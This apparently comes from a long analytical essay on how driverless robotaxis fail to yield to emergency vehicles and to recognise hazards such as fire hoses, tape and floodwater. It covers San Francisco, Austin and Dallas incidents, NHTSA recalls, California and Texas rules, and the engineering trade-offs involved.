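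When a car is stationary and has time to spare, a person can make the judgement for it, as the technical supervisor does in Germany. For example, the person can see that the vehicles ahead belong to mourners and are not in a traffic jam, and tell the car to wait. A car travelling at 30 mph with a pedestrian 18 metres away has no time to consult anyone, so it must rely on what its designers wrote down or trained into it beforehand.

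## Yielding to fire engines, ambulances and police cars

When a fire engine with its siren on comes up behind a driverless car, the car usually has a few seconds to get out of the way, which is too short for a remote operator to make the decision. But the law on yielding is quite specific, so a programmer might expect to need only to translate a single provision into code.

### What the law asks

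California's *Vehicle Code section 21806* requires drivers to yield on the "immediate approach" of an emergency vehicle that is sounding a siren and showing a red lamp visible from 1,000 feet (305 metres) ahead. Unless a traffic officer directs otherwise, they must immediately drive to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stay stopped until the vehicle has passed.

Pulling over to the right works well on a wide street with a free kerb. But a driverless car may be first in line at a red light, with a full lane of traffic to its right, when an ambulance comes up behind. The car can't reach the right-hand edge without entering the junction against the light. Many human drivers would creep over the line and to one side to open a gap. An officer who commented on one of the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports in April 2022 had long pictured two driverless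 cars side by side at a red light, neither moving for the emergency vehicle behind them.

The principles of D'Amato and colleagues would probably keep the car behind the line, because no collision is imminent. California's certification might allow the car to cross the line to make way for an ambulance, because it makes an exception for safety. But that exception covers only the car's occupants and other road users, so it would not cover a patient waiting at home for the ambulance.

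On a narrow street with parked cars along both kerbs, a car in the only lane is already as far right as it can go, and stopping there blocks the road. It would help more by reversing, pulling into a driveway, or driving ahead of the fire engine to the next junction.

The rule is also of little help outside a fire station, because the duty to yield begins only when the siren sounds. The nearest free stretch of kerb may be in front of the station door. A car that stops there before the siren starts has not yet broken this rule, even though it is blocking the fire engine's way out.

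Fire crews sometimes need room when they aren't using a siren. In March 2023 a San Francisco ladder truck was returning from a call with its siren and emergency lights off when it met two empty cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The cars were stopped in a bus lane opposite a row of double-parked cars, and the truck could not fit between them. The officer rang the truck's bell and gave a short blast of the air horn, and at least one of the Cruise cars moved a few inches. The double-parked drivers were partly to blame, but a person sitting in either Cruise car would have understood the bell.

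### Ten seconds to get out of the way

Suppose a driverless car waiting at a junction detects a fire engine's siren 150 metres behind it. The fire engine is approaching at 15 metres a second (34 mph), so it will arrive in 10 seconds. If the car needs two seconds to confirm that the sound is a siren and locate it, and one more to choose where to go, it has seven seconds left to move. Moving 12 metres forward and to the side, with gentle acceleration and braking, takes just under six seconds, so the car clears the way with about a second to spare.

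If it detects the siren at 100 metres, it has only 6.7 seconds altogether, and the engine has to brake.

If a remote helper takes 30 seconds to answer, the fire engine will already have been there for 20 seconds. For the helper to answer before the engine arrives, the car would have to detect the siren from more than 450 metres away, and the helper would still need time to understand the scene. The car therefore has to avoid blocking the engine without remote help, although a helper can shorten a blockage once it has happened.

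### Hearing the siren and seeing the lights

The car must first detect the siren through outside microphones. Sound weakens by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a siren that measures 120 decibels at three metres measures about 86 at 150 metres in the open, and less with buildings or lorries in between. Wind and traffic noise may then hide it. The program must also distinguish a siren from a car alarm or a song on a radio, usually by the way its pitch rises and falls. One cycle of a slow wail can take about five seconds, so a program that waited for a full cycle would use up half the time available.

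The car next has to work out where the sound is coming from, which it can do by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. If two microphones are 1.5 metres apart across the roof, the sound of a siren directly to the left reaches the left one about 4.4 milliseconds earlier. Sound from directly ahead or directly behind reaches both at once, so the car needs at least one more microphone, further forward or back, to tell the two apart. Echoes are harder to deal with. If an office block hides an ambulance in a side street and the building across the road reflects its siren, the car may look for the ambulance in the wrong street.

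Cameras can locate an emergency vehicle more exactly than microphones once it is in view. A red lamp in a single picture could be a brake light or a shop sign, so the program has to compare several pictures. If the lamp flashes twice a second and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the lamp will be lit in two or three pictures, then dark in the next two or three. Cameras fail when a bus hides the lamps, or when the emergency vehicle comes round a corner too late for the car to move out of its way. Microphones can pick up a siren from round a corner, so a car needs both.

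Outside observers often can't tell which of these steps went wrong. On 21 March 2023, a San Francisco battalion chief was driving along Palou Avenue with lights and siren on when an oncoming Waymo car turned left across his path and stopped in front of him for about a minute. The car may never have detected the siren, or it may have detected it halfway through the turn and stopped as programmed. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and an investigator would need the car's records to choose between them.

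### Predicting the emergency vehicle's route

Drivers on emergency calls may break ordinary traffic rules, which makes their routes harder to predict. On 17 August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a San Francisco fire engine that had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light on its way to an emergency. Cruise's manager for the city said this had made it harder for the car to work out the engine's path (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s streets*). The passenger in the Cruise car went to hospital. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in the city while the state investigated, days after a state commission had voted to let it expand.

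The manager's explanation is believable but a weak excuse, because fire engines use the oncoming lane whenever their own is blocked. A prediction program built on the assumption that vehicles stay in their lanes needs a separate assumption for any vehicle with a siren, which may use the whole width of the road and ignore traffic lights. Suppose a car would take two seconds to cross the path of an approaching engine. At 15 metres a second, the engine covers 30 metres in that time, so the car must stay out of the junction unless it can rule out an engine within 30 metres, plus a safety margin, in every lane. A car that does this will sometimes wait at a green light for an engine that turns off earlier, delaying other drivers by a few seconds.

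### Choosing where to go, and when to leave

A driverless car can detect a fire engine and predict its route but still stop in the wrong place. At 4:06 in the morning on 5 April 2022, Engine 12 was heading to a fire in San Francisco when it came up behind a refuse lorry that had stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone round the lorry, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped beside it. The engine could not move until the lorry's driver ran back and moved the lorry.

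The stopping place mattered so much because it affected how much room the fire engine had. Suppose the usable road is 7 metres wide, the lorry 2.5 metres and the car 2. Side by side they leave 2.5 metres, and a fire engine with its mirrors needs about 3. If the car had stopped 20 metres short of the lorry, the engine would have had 4.5 metres to pass the lorry and then 5 to pass the car. For each possible stopping place, the planner should therefore check whether the engine could still get through if the car stopped there, a check that "pull over and stop" leaves out.

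Some streets have no good stopping place within reach. On 25 April 2023 a ladder truck turned into Roanoke Street, which has a single lane between two rows of parked cars, and met a Waymo car coming the other way. The car stopped within ten feet. A firefighter asked the remote worker to direct the car into the driveway beside it, and the worker replied, "yes, I understand", but the car did not move. The truck reversed out and took another street. Halder and colleagues rank clearing the way for an ambulance above staying in the lane. That ranking would help a car choose the driveway if its planner included the driveway among its options.

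Driverless cars have also failed at the last step, which is to wait. On the same day as the Palou Avenue incident, the battalion chief was passing another Waymo car on Dolores Street. The car moved right to let him by, then appeared to turn sharply back towards the rear of his vehicle, and he accelerated to avoid being hit.

Fire departments often send several vehicles to one call, so a car that waits for only one to pass can still get in the way. If a ladder truck follows six seconds behind an engine at 15 metres a second, it is 90 metres back. A car that pulls out as soon as the engine has passed will be moving slowly in the lane when the truck arrives. The car can reduce this risk by waiting until it has detected no siren for several seconds, though this slightly delays the traffic behind it.

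### Fire engines blocked in their stations

The clearest failures in the San Francisco reports happened at fire station doors. At 9:41 pm on 4 May 2023, dispatchers sent Engine 36 to a building alarm, but a driverless car had stopped in front of the station door. The crew got out and tried unsuccessfully to make it move until a chief cancelled the call about four minutes later. The car drove away only after the engine had backed into the station.

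A month later, on the morning of 5 June, a Waymo car with a passenger blocked Engine 2 as it was leaving for a medical call. The passenger got out and walked away, leaving the car where it was. Two days later another Waymo car blocked the same engine for more than eight minutes on another medical call. The reports do not record what happened to the patients.

The table lists five cases from spring 2023 in which firefighters tried to get a Waymo car moved through the company's remote staff.

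| Date | Place | What the remote worker did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Roanoke Street | Said he understood the request | Truck took another street |
| 9 May | Webster Street station | Could not reverse the car or let firefighters move it | Truck drove round the block |
| 30 May | Noe Street | Said a person had to come and move it | Car moved itself after about 6 minutes |
| 5 June | Powell Street station | Tried to override the car | Engine left after more than 2 minutes |
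| 7 June | Powell Street station | Had the car put into manual mode | More than 8 minutes |

In most of these cases a remote worker answered, and much of the delay came while they tried to deal with the car. A faster answer would have saved little time unless the worker could also move the car or let a firefighter move it.

The local news site Mission Local (2023) counted 55 fire department reports by 8 August 2023, most written since May. The reports also cover cars that drove into emergency scenes and over fire hoses. The increase came as the companies were expanding, but part of it is probably due to better reporting. In late April, a senior officer who suspected that many incidents were going unrecorded had told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up.

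The reports are good evidence that these failures happened, since crews recorded times, places and number plates soon afterwards. They are much weaker evidence about how driverless cars compare with human drivers, because firefighters did not write a similar report each time a person blocked them, and the companies' accounts are missing. Still, a fire engine blocked by an empty car is a different kind of problem from one blocked by a car with a driver, who can usually hear someone shouting.

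### The ambulance at the Austin shooting

Three years later, driverless cars got in the way at a much more serious emergency. A gunman opened fire in a nightlife district of Austin, Texas, early on 1 March 2026, and the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in front of an ambulance in the middle of Nueces Street, and the ambulance had to take another route. Commander Roger Patterson of the city's emergency medical service described the incident to councillors in April, according to The Austin Chronicle.

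According to Waymo's account in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, a rider hailed the car after the shooting. As the car neared the pickup point, it detected that the road was blocked and began a U-turn. Waymo said that when another ambulance appeared halfway through the turn, the car "briefly yielded" and an officer helped it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a bystander's video shows the officer moving the car within two minutes of arriving.

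If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the ambulance but responded by stopping across the road, as the Cruise car had stopped beside the refuse lorry four years earlier. Finishing the turn might have cleared the street, if there was room.

The city's medical chief, Robert Luckritz, said on the Monday after the shooting that medics had been on the scene within 57 seconds. According to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, he added that he did not believe the blockage had affected any patient's outcome. This fits Patterson's timeline, in which the blocked ambulance was not the first to respond, but it leaves open whether later ambulances, which were needed to carry people away, lost time.

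Patterson later told councillors that, minutes after the Nueces Street incident, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and then found four or five Waymo cars stacked up at a nearby junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried to direct the cars with hand signals. One car stopping for two minutes could be an isolated error, but several cars stopped in the same corridor look more like shared software responding to the scene in the same way, though a queue behind one stuck car could also look like this.

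Other incidents have happened since. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body-camera video of a deputy constable in Dallas who had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. On 14 September 2026, according to AutoSpies, another empty Waymo car got into a slow stand-off with an Austin fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights flashing. A hotel guest's video of the stand-off shows that such failures had not stopped, though one video can't show whether they are becoming rarer.

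Police cars sometimes need traffic to stay behind them instead of moving aside. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes of a motorway to hold traffic back while somebody clears debris ahead. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that on 6 November 2026 a Waymo car near San Francisco tried to get past the patrol cars, and officers steered into its path until it stayed back. A car that had learned only to pull over for a siren would have no suitable response. A driverless car has to infer that the slow police cars are a moving barrier, which human drivers usually grasp from the weaving.

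### The federal letter and what followed

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA had found a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, including by blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights. Morrison rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He called the failure a "functional insufficiency", engineers' term for a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the task. If the design is at fault, a company can't dismiss a blocked ambulance as a one-off software fault.

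The letter was strongly worded but had little legal substance. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that it named no company and set no performance standard. NHTSA told developers to expect meetings by the end of July at which they would present solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not deal with significant safety concerns. The obvious target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), was Waymo, which was then running driverless cars in 11 American cities. A week after the letter, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, and Waymo declined to comment.

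In June, Waymo had already recalled its software because of how its cars behaved in motorway construction zones. According to the NHTSA recall report, the update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when the cars detect that they may be in such a zone. This improvement is useful but narrow, because the Austin and San Francisco blockages happened on city streets.

On 30 July NHTSA announced that it would update its non-binding 2017 guidance for developers and open a public docket on subjects including emergency crews and remote assistance. The same package included an exemption for Zoox covering up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, so the agency was asking for better behaviour while allowing more cars onto the road. Morrison told Reuters he would use the agency's enforcement powers if the problems continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless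 vehicles* (2026).

### Answering in 30 seconds, leaving in two minutes

Since 1 July 2026, a company that runs driverless cars in California must keep a phone line for emergency crews, and a remote human operator must answer it within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link so that a firefighter standing beside it can talk to an operator. The California DMV also requires companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override and to update annually their plans for dealing with those crews.

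Local emergency officials may also send a geofencing directive, an electronic order for driverless cars to leave an area and stay out until the incident is over. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit if its cars break the order.

The override most directly addresses what went wrong in San Francisco. In 2023 Waymo's staff told firefighters at the Webster Street station that they could not move the car themselves, while in Austin and Dallas an officer got in and drove. But moving a robotaxi takes an officer away from treating people or directing traffic. Firefighters also have to know how to take over each model. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) describes a study for the Texas transport department that produced two guides for emergency crews, one on recognising automated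 vehicles and one on dealing with them.

California's Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds to these duties from July 2028. Legal 500 lists the main ones:

- **Directives:** companies must acknowledge each geofencing message within two minutes.
- **Remote staff:** they must have enough capacity for the largest number of cars that may need help at once. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
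- **Local technicians:** they must send somebody at once when a car is stuck, blocks emergency access or needs help on site. That person must be able to drive or tow it away.
- **Records:** they must report response times and obstructions to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish summaries for each company.

The capacity rule matters because many cars can get stuck together, as Waymo's did at dead traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut in 2025. Suppose 300 cars need help at the same moment, the company has 30 remote workers, and each request takes two minutes. The last 30 cars will wait 18 minutes for a worker. If one of them is outside a fire station, answering the emergency line in 30 seconds won't help unless the company can move that car to the front of the queue.

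The law's penalty for blocking an emergency operation is of limited use because it applies only after 30 minutes. The longest station blockage in the table lasted a little over eight minutes, and the officer in Austin moved the car in about two, so the company would not have been penalised for any of these incidents. Yet an eight-minute delay can matter a great deal to someone who can't breathe. The quarterly figures may put more pressure on companies, since they should also cover short obstructions and let cities compare companies.

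Texas has focused more on permits and liability. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new state regulations will require companies to be licensed and have emergency response plans. According to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news report, state law makes the owner of a driverless car or the holder of its permit liable for traffic offences while the driving system is engaged. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit, which gives officials a strong sanction after a bad incident. However, having a response plan doesn't improve a car's ability to recognise an ambulance.

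A bill in Congress would extend much of California's approach nationwide. Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from California, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 3 August 2026. Under the main provisions Fischer describes, companies would have to give emergency crews a guide to each vehicle and answer a round-the-clock hotline within 30 seconds. Officials could order cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have two minutes to comply. The most important provision for the driving itself would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the cars must support emergency crews. Companies that break the law would face civil penalties. According to Legal 500, the bill is unlikely to advance in this Congress, though its contents could end up in a larger transport bill.

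### Can geofencing replace the car's judgement?

A geofencing directive works best at a fixed place that officials know about. In Austin, an order at 2:00 would have given cars until 2:02 to start leaving, four minutes before the blockage on Nueces Street. It might also have kept the other Waymo cars out of the ambulance corridor. An order at 2:05 would have been too late for Nueces Street, because cars would have had until 2:07 to start leaving. In the first minutes of a shooting, somebody has to think of driverless cars, draw the area on a map and send the order, while also sending ambulances.

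A driverless car also needs judgement to leave the area. A car 500 metres inside the boundary that averages 4 metres a second through late-night traffic needs just over two minutes to get out. In that time it has to choose a route and pull over for any ambulances it meets, which the order is meant to protect. If it can't do that safely, the order may briefly make conditions on the streets worse.

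Directives hardly help a fire engine on its way to a call. At 15 metres a second, the engine covers 1.8 kilometres in two minutes, so every car along the route would have to leave before it set out. A city could instead automatically send cars the routes of its emergency vehicles, which would give them far more warning than a siren does. Each car would still have to find a place to stop, and the system would fail whenever an emergency vehicle's driver changed route to avoid a blockage.

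At places that never change, a map is almost all a company needs to keep its cars out of the way. The company knows where the fire stations are and can forbid its cars to stop outside them, so no car has to recognise a station door or guess whether an engine is about to leave. After the Roanoke Street incident, a person in another Waymo car told the firefighters that he would recommend closing that area to the company's cars because the streets were too narrow. This is a sensible precaution, but closing every narrow street would leave many residents without a service.

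A geofencing directive also gives a good driver information that no sensor could provide. Even a careful human driver can't see a shooting three streets away, which is why police close roads to people too. Directives would therefore still be useful if the cars became very good at yielding, as long as regulators don't accept them as a substitute for yielding well. A directive may also keep cars from reaching people who need help. The Waymo car in Nueces Street was on its way to pick up somebody who wanted to leave, and a directive would have stopped it from getting there.

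## Recognising fire hoses and other hazards that no sign announces

Officials can send a geofencing directive only once they know about an emergency, so a driverless car already nearby has to recognise the scene for itself. Firefighters seldom have time to put up road signs before they park an engine across the lane and run hoses over the road.

### What a hose is for, and what the law says

A charged hose is full of water under pressure. It may carry water from a hydrant to the fire engine or from the engine to the crew. If a car bursts the hose from the hydrant, the crew has only the water in the engine's tank. Suppose the tank holds 500 gallons and a crew inside a burning house uses 150 a minute. The water will run out in three minutes and 20 seconds. DriveSmartBC's *Driving Over a Fire Hose*, a Canadian road-safety page, points out that firefighters who lose their water can't fight the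 fire and are in danger themselves.

Human drivers also drive over fire hoses. KEYT's *Fire officials warn drivers to watch for driving over fire hoses* (2023) describes a fire in Paso Robles, California, where several drivers ignored the emergency vehicles blocking the road and hit the supply hose, which damaged it and delayed the water.

California's *Vehicle Code section 21708* forbids anyone to drive over or damage a hose that a fire department is using, unless the crew has put down ramps or similar devices to protect it. Arizona's *28-897. Crossing fire hose* has a similar ban, with an exception where the fire official in command directs traffic over the hose.

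An engineer could easily write California's rule as a formula stating that the car is never on an unprotected hose. But a monitor can apply that formula only if the perception program identifies hoses. If the program has no category for them, the car can drive over one without the monitor recording a violation.

A second British Columbia rule is easier for a machine to follow. According to DriveSmartBC, nobody may drive or park within 150 metres of a fire engine that has stopped to answer an alarm. A three-metre-high fire engine seen from 150 metres away spans more than one degree of the view, and it has flashing lights. A car that obeyed this rule would rarely get close enough to a hose to need to recognise it.

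### Hoses in San Francisco

Shortly before midnight on 12 June 2022, Engine 14 was supplying water to another engine at a San Francisco fire through large charged hoses laid across the street. An empty driverless car stopped at the hoses, then accelerated to between 10 and 15 mph and drove over them. The San Francisco Fire Department recorded no injuries or damage. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) reports that city officials later identified the car as one of Cruise's in a letter to state regulators.

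It nearly happened again on 22 January 2023, when another Cruise car drove into a fire scene on Hayes Street. A firefighter shouted at it twice, banged on the bonnet and then smashed a window, and the car stopped. Two days later and a few streets away, a Cruise car drove quickly between an engine and its crew and stopped on their hose. The crew reached an operator through the car's intercom, but moving the car took another five minutes.

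Waymo's cars had the same difficulty. On 9 February 2023, police and firefighters were responding to an explosion and fire in a garage in the Sunset District when a Waymo car began inching towards a hose that the crew had just filled with water. In body-camera video that Mission Local published that May, an officer shouts "No! You stay!" and puts a burning flare in front of the car, but neither worked. The officers eventually parked the car in the middle of the junction, and the officer with the flare decided it was useful there as a barricade.

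On 9 May 2023 a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose and a metal fitting that splits the flow outside Station 2, and stopped only when firefighters approached it. One fire official estimated the damage at several thousand dollars.

The June 2022 case is the most puzzling of these because the car stopped first. It may have stopped for the hoses, which would mean that it detected something and then treated it as something it could drive over. Or it may have stopped for one of the people nearby and never detected the hoses, which would be a different fault and need a different repair.

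### Seeing a hose in time

Small objects are hard to detect from a safe stopping distance. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 5.6 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, so it must recognise a hose from about 18 metres away to stop in time. At that distance, a hose 6.4 cm thick appears about 0.2 degrees high. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds, assuming a camera with 36 pixels per degree. All these figures are illustrative.

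| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Apparent height of the hose | Height in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 32 m | 0.11° | 4 pixels |
| 25 mph | 18 m | 0.20° | 7 pixels |
| 10 mph | 4 m | 0.87° | 31 pixels |

Lidar has a similar problem. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, only one or two will hit the hose from 18 metres, and the program may filter out so few points as noise. A hose that the crew has laid but not yet filled has the same legal protection but is even harder to detect, because it may be only a centimetre high, or about one pixel in the 25 mph case.

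The hose's length helps, since a hose across a seven-metre street forms a line almost 800 pixels long in the same picture. However, a strip of tar, a painted stop line or the shadow of a lamp post can look similar.

Developers usually train a perception program on pictures in which people have labelled objects such as cars, cyclists and cones. The program then tends to assign whatever it detects to one of those categories. The direct way to make it recognise hoses is to add a category for them and collect thousands of pictures of hoses, wet and dry, straight and coiled, by day and by night.

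Engineers can also program a car to detect obstacles without identifying them. One method fits a surface to the road and flags anything that rises more than a set height above it. A threshold of 5 cm will catch a charged hose but miss an empty one. Lowering it to 1 cm will catch both, but will also flag wet leaves, manhole covers and measurement errors. Another method flags any part of the image that fits none of the known categories well. This can find hazards nobody anticipated, but it can miss an object if the classifier assigns it to the wrong category with high confidence, such as a white hose classified as a painted line.

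Either method takes time to confirm what it has found. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and the program waits for three in a row to give the same result, a car moving at 25 mph travels more than three metres in the meantime. The car can make up for this by slowing down early. Driving the last 100 metres before a fire engine at 10 mph instead of 25 adds only about 13 seconds, and it makes the hose look more than four times as high from the last point where the car can start braking and still stop in time.

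### Knowing what the object means

A plastic bag in the road may be bigger than a fire hose, and most drivers would rightly drive over it. A driverless car that detects both still has to determine which one to avoid. It should avoid the hose because someone at the other end needs the water. Weight and hardness are a poor guide here, since driving over either object would barely jolt the car.

Waymo's software has made a similar misjudgement about a utility pole. On 21 May 2024 one of its cars, with nobody inside, hit a wooden pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen when the perception system gave a pole in the car's intended path a "low damage score", the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.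 Waymo changed the software and added the missing edges to the map, and all 672 affected cars had both updates by 6 June.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a critical blog post, raises the right question about this repair, which is how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the cars could drive down the middle of an alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when a car pulled over where the map wrongly implied that it was safe.

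A better damage score would protect poles but might not protect hoses. If the score measures only harm to the car and its passengers, a hose should score low because driving over it does them little harm. To score it high, the software has to count harm to people who may be inside a building, out of sight of every sensor.

Chains and gates pose a different problem because they are thin and often hang well above the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo cars and such barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Some resulted from how the software detected the barrier, and others from how it then responded. Waymo installed new software across its fleet in November and December 2024, and says this made such collisions much less likely. When NHTSA closed its wider investigation of the cars in July 2025, it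 cited the recalls for poles and barriers. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency had earlier said several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid.

Floodwater is the clearest example of a hazard that a driverless car detected but handled badly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

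When a driverless car can't tell a puddle from a flood, slowing down doesn't help much if the water is deep, because the car can float at any speed. For example, a car that weighs 2,200 kg, covers nine square metres of road and has its floor 15 cm above the ground starts to float in water about 40 cm deep if little water leaks in. Cameras and lidar detect mainly the surface, so the car should stop before the water unless it has other evidence of the depth, such as a visible kerb.

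The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could run. This was meant to keep them away from such water while it worked on a permanent remedy. A month later another of its cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta, according to a headline listed alongside ABC News' *Waymo car disrupts first responders of deadly Dallas apartment complex fire* (2026). The restrictions applied to faster roads, so the car may have been on a road they didn't cover rather than one where the controls failed.

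Small objects can also endanger the car. On 4 July 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Francisco drove over a small firework and caught fire. Waymo was still evaluating the incident when CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco* reported it.

### When the road itself has changed its purpose

Smoke, flares and tape mean that people have closed the road or are using it for something else. On the night of 21 March 2023, a storm in San Francisco brought down trees and the overhead wires that power trolleybuses. Firefighters closed part of Clay Street with caution tape and folding warning boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a hanging wire on their roofs and dragged it half a block, going through a second line of tape on the way. They stopped when the wire pulled tight. Two Cruise employees took manual control and backed the cars down the hill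 to free them. Muni, the city's public transport operator, had already cut the power at the firefighters' request. Otherwise, the result could have been much worse. The fire department's report mentions no later change to the software.

A car should treat a line of tape as a wall. A program that treats tape as an object will classify it as harmless, since it weighs almost nothing and breaks when a car touches it. Developers design their programs to ignore steam and exhaust fumes so that cars don't brake for them, but a program that filters out every cloud will also ignore smoke, one of the best signs of a fire.

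In December 2025, almost three years after the officer's attempt in the Sunset District, a Waymo car apparently carrying a passenger drove past flares into a fire scene on Melrose Avenue in Hollywood. Witnesses told KABC that the car stayed about ten minutes before turning round (*Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood*, 2025).

An officer's gestures outrank signs and traffic lights. To read them, a program first has to find the person and decide whether they have authority over traffic, usually from a uniform or reflective vest. It then estimates the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each picture and follows them over time, because a single picture of a raised arm could be the start of "stop" or the middle of "come on". The program must also decide which driver the officer is addressing. From 20 metres away, the officer sees drivers in neighbouring lanes, 3.5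 metres apart, only about ten degrees apart, so the program has to estimate precisely which way the officer is facing.

A car that mistakes a "stop" gesture for "go" may hit somebody, while the opposite mistake wastes time, so it is sensible to stop when a gesture is unclear. But stopping can still cause trouble at a fire. On 26 April 2023 a Cruise car stopped 10 to 15 feet behind a fire engine on Pine Street, in the space a ladder truck needed. An officer waved his arms to send the car round the engine. The car eventually crept forward to within about six feet of the engine and nearly reached a hose.

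A more recent case ended better, at least by Waymo's account. On 20 November 2026 police in Phoenix were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. Waymo told FOX 10 Phoenix (*Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*) that an officer strung tape from a pole to a patrol car while an empty Waymo car waited to turn. Waymo said the tape then fell and the car inched forward, but stopped when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled. The station's report instead describes the car driving through the tape and getting stuck in the junction. If Waymo's version is right, the car responded correctly to the officer but treated the fallen tape as if the police had reopened the road. A person who had just watched the officer put the tape up would have known the road was still closed.

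A Waymo car needed to make the same kind of inference during a traffic break near San Francisco on 6 November 2026, when it tried to get past weaving highway patrol cars. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes the car trying to speed past in the left lane while workers stood on the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* gives a milder account of the same footage, in which the car edges towards an opening and hesitates before an officer closes it. Jalopnik's headline is misleading either way, because the car never got past.

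In both versions the car was looking for a gap. A planner should usually do that behind slow vehicles, but not when the gap is part of a barrier. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks driverless cars are safer than human drivers overall. But he told a local station that they can identify everything on the road and still often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The highway patrol had not contacted Waymo, so the car had received no notice of what the officers were doing.

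### Construction zones and a repair that did not hold

A row of cones raises the same problem as the patrol cars. If the cones stand six metres apart, a planner that treats each one as a separate object will find plenty of room for a two-metre-wide car to pass between them. The planner has to treat the whole row as the edge of the road.

In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted its motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. In the second case, a planner that penalises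 hitting a slow lorry more than crossing a line of cones will avoid the lorry by moving into the closed lane, where there may be people on foot.

In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Elliot Slade described a ride he took with his fiancée. As the lanes merged, the car moved into the construction lane and sped up for about 20 seconds, to 70 mph by his account. At that speed, a car covers about 600 metres in 20 seconds. He could see police and what he took to be trucks ahead, and nobody from Waymo answered until the car had left the motorway and pulled over.

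Waymo recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other motorway hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. The company also made remote assistance more available in construction zones. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt. Six days later the California DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" to the public, and Waymo suspended motorway rides in its other markets too. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults.

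The November incident proves that the June repair was incomplete. The repair may still have helped, because the cars may have passed hundreds of other construction zones correctly since then. A fair comparison would need the number of zones they met before and after the repair. But construction workers have little protection from a car at motorway speed, so the DMV had good reason not to wait for that comparison.

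### A longer list, or more caution?

Waymo has mostly dealt with these hazards one at a time. After a car hits a pole or a chain, or drives into a flood, the company changes its software, maps or operating limits so that the fleet handles that hazard better. The advantages are that engineers know exactly what to test and that one update reaches thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a human driver who learns to avoid a hose does not pass that lesson on to other drivers.

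The weakness is that somebody has to meet each hazard before developers write a response to it. Suppose each of 1,000 kinds of rare hazard turns up once in a billion miles, and a fleet drives 200 million miles a year. After a year the cars will have met about 180 of them, leaving about 820 without a response. Developers can speed this up by staging hazards on a test track and studying fire department reports, but only for hazards they think of.

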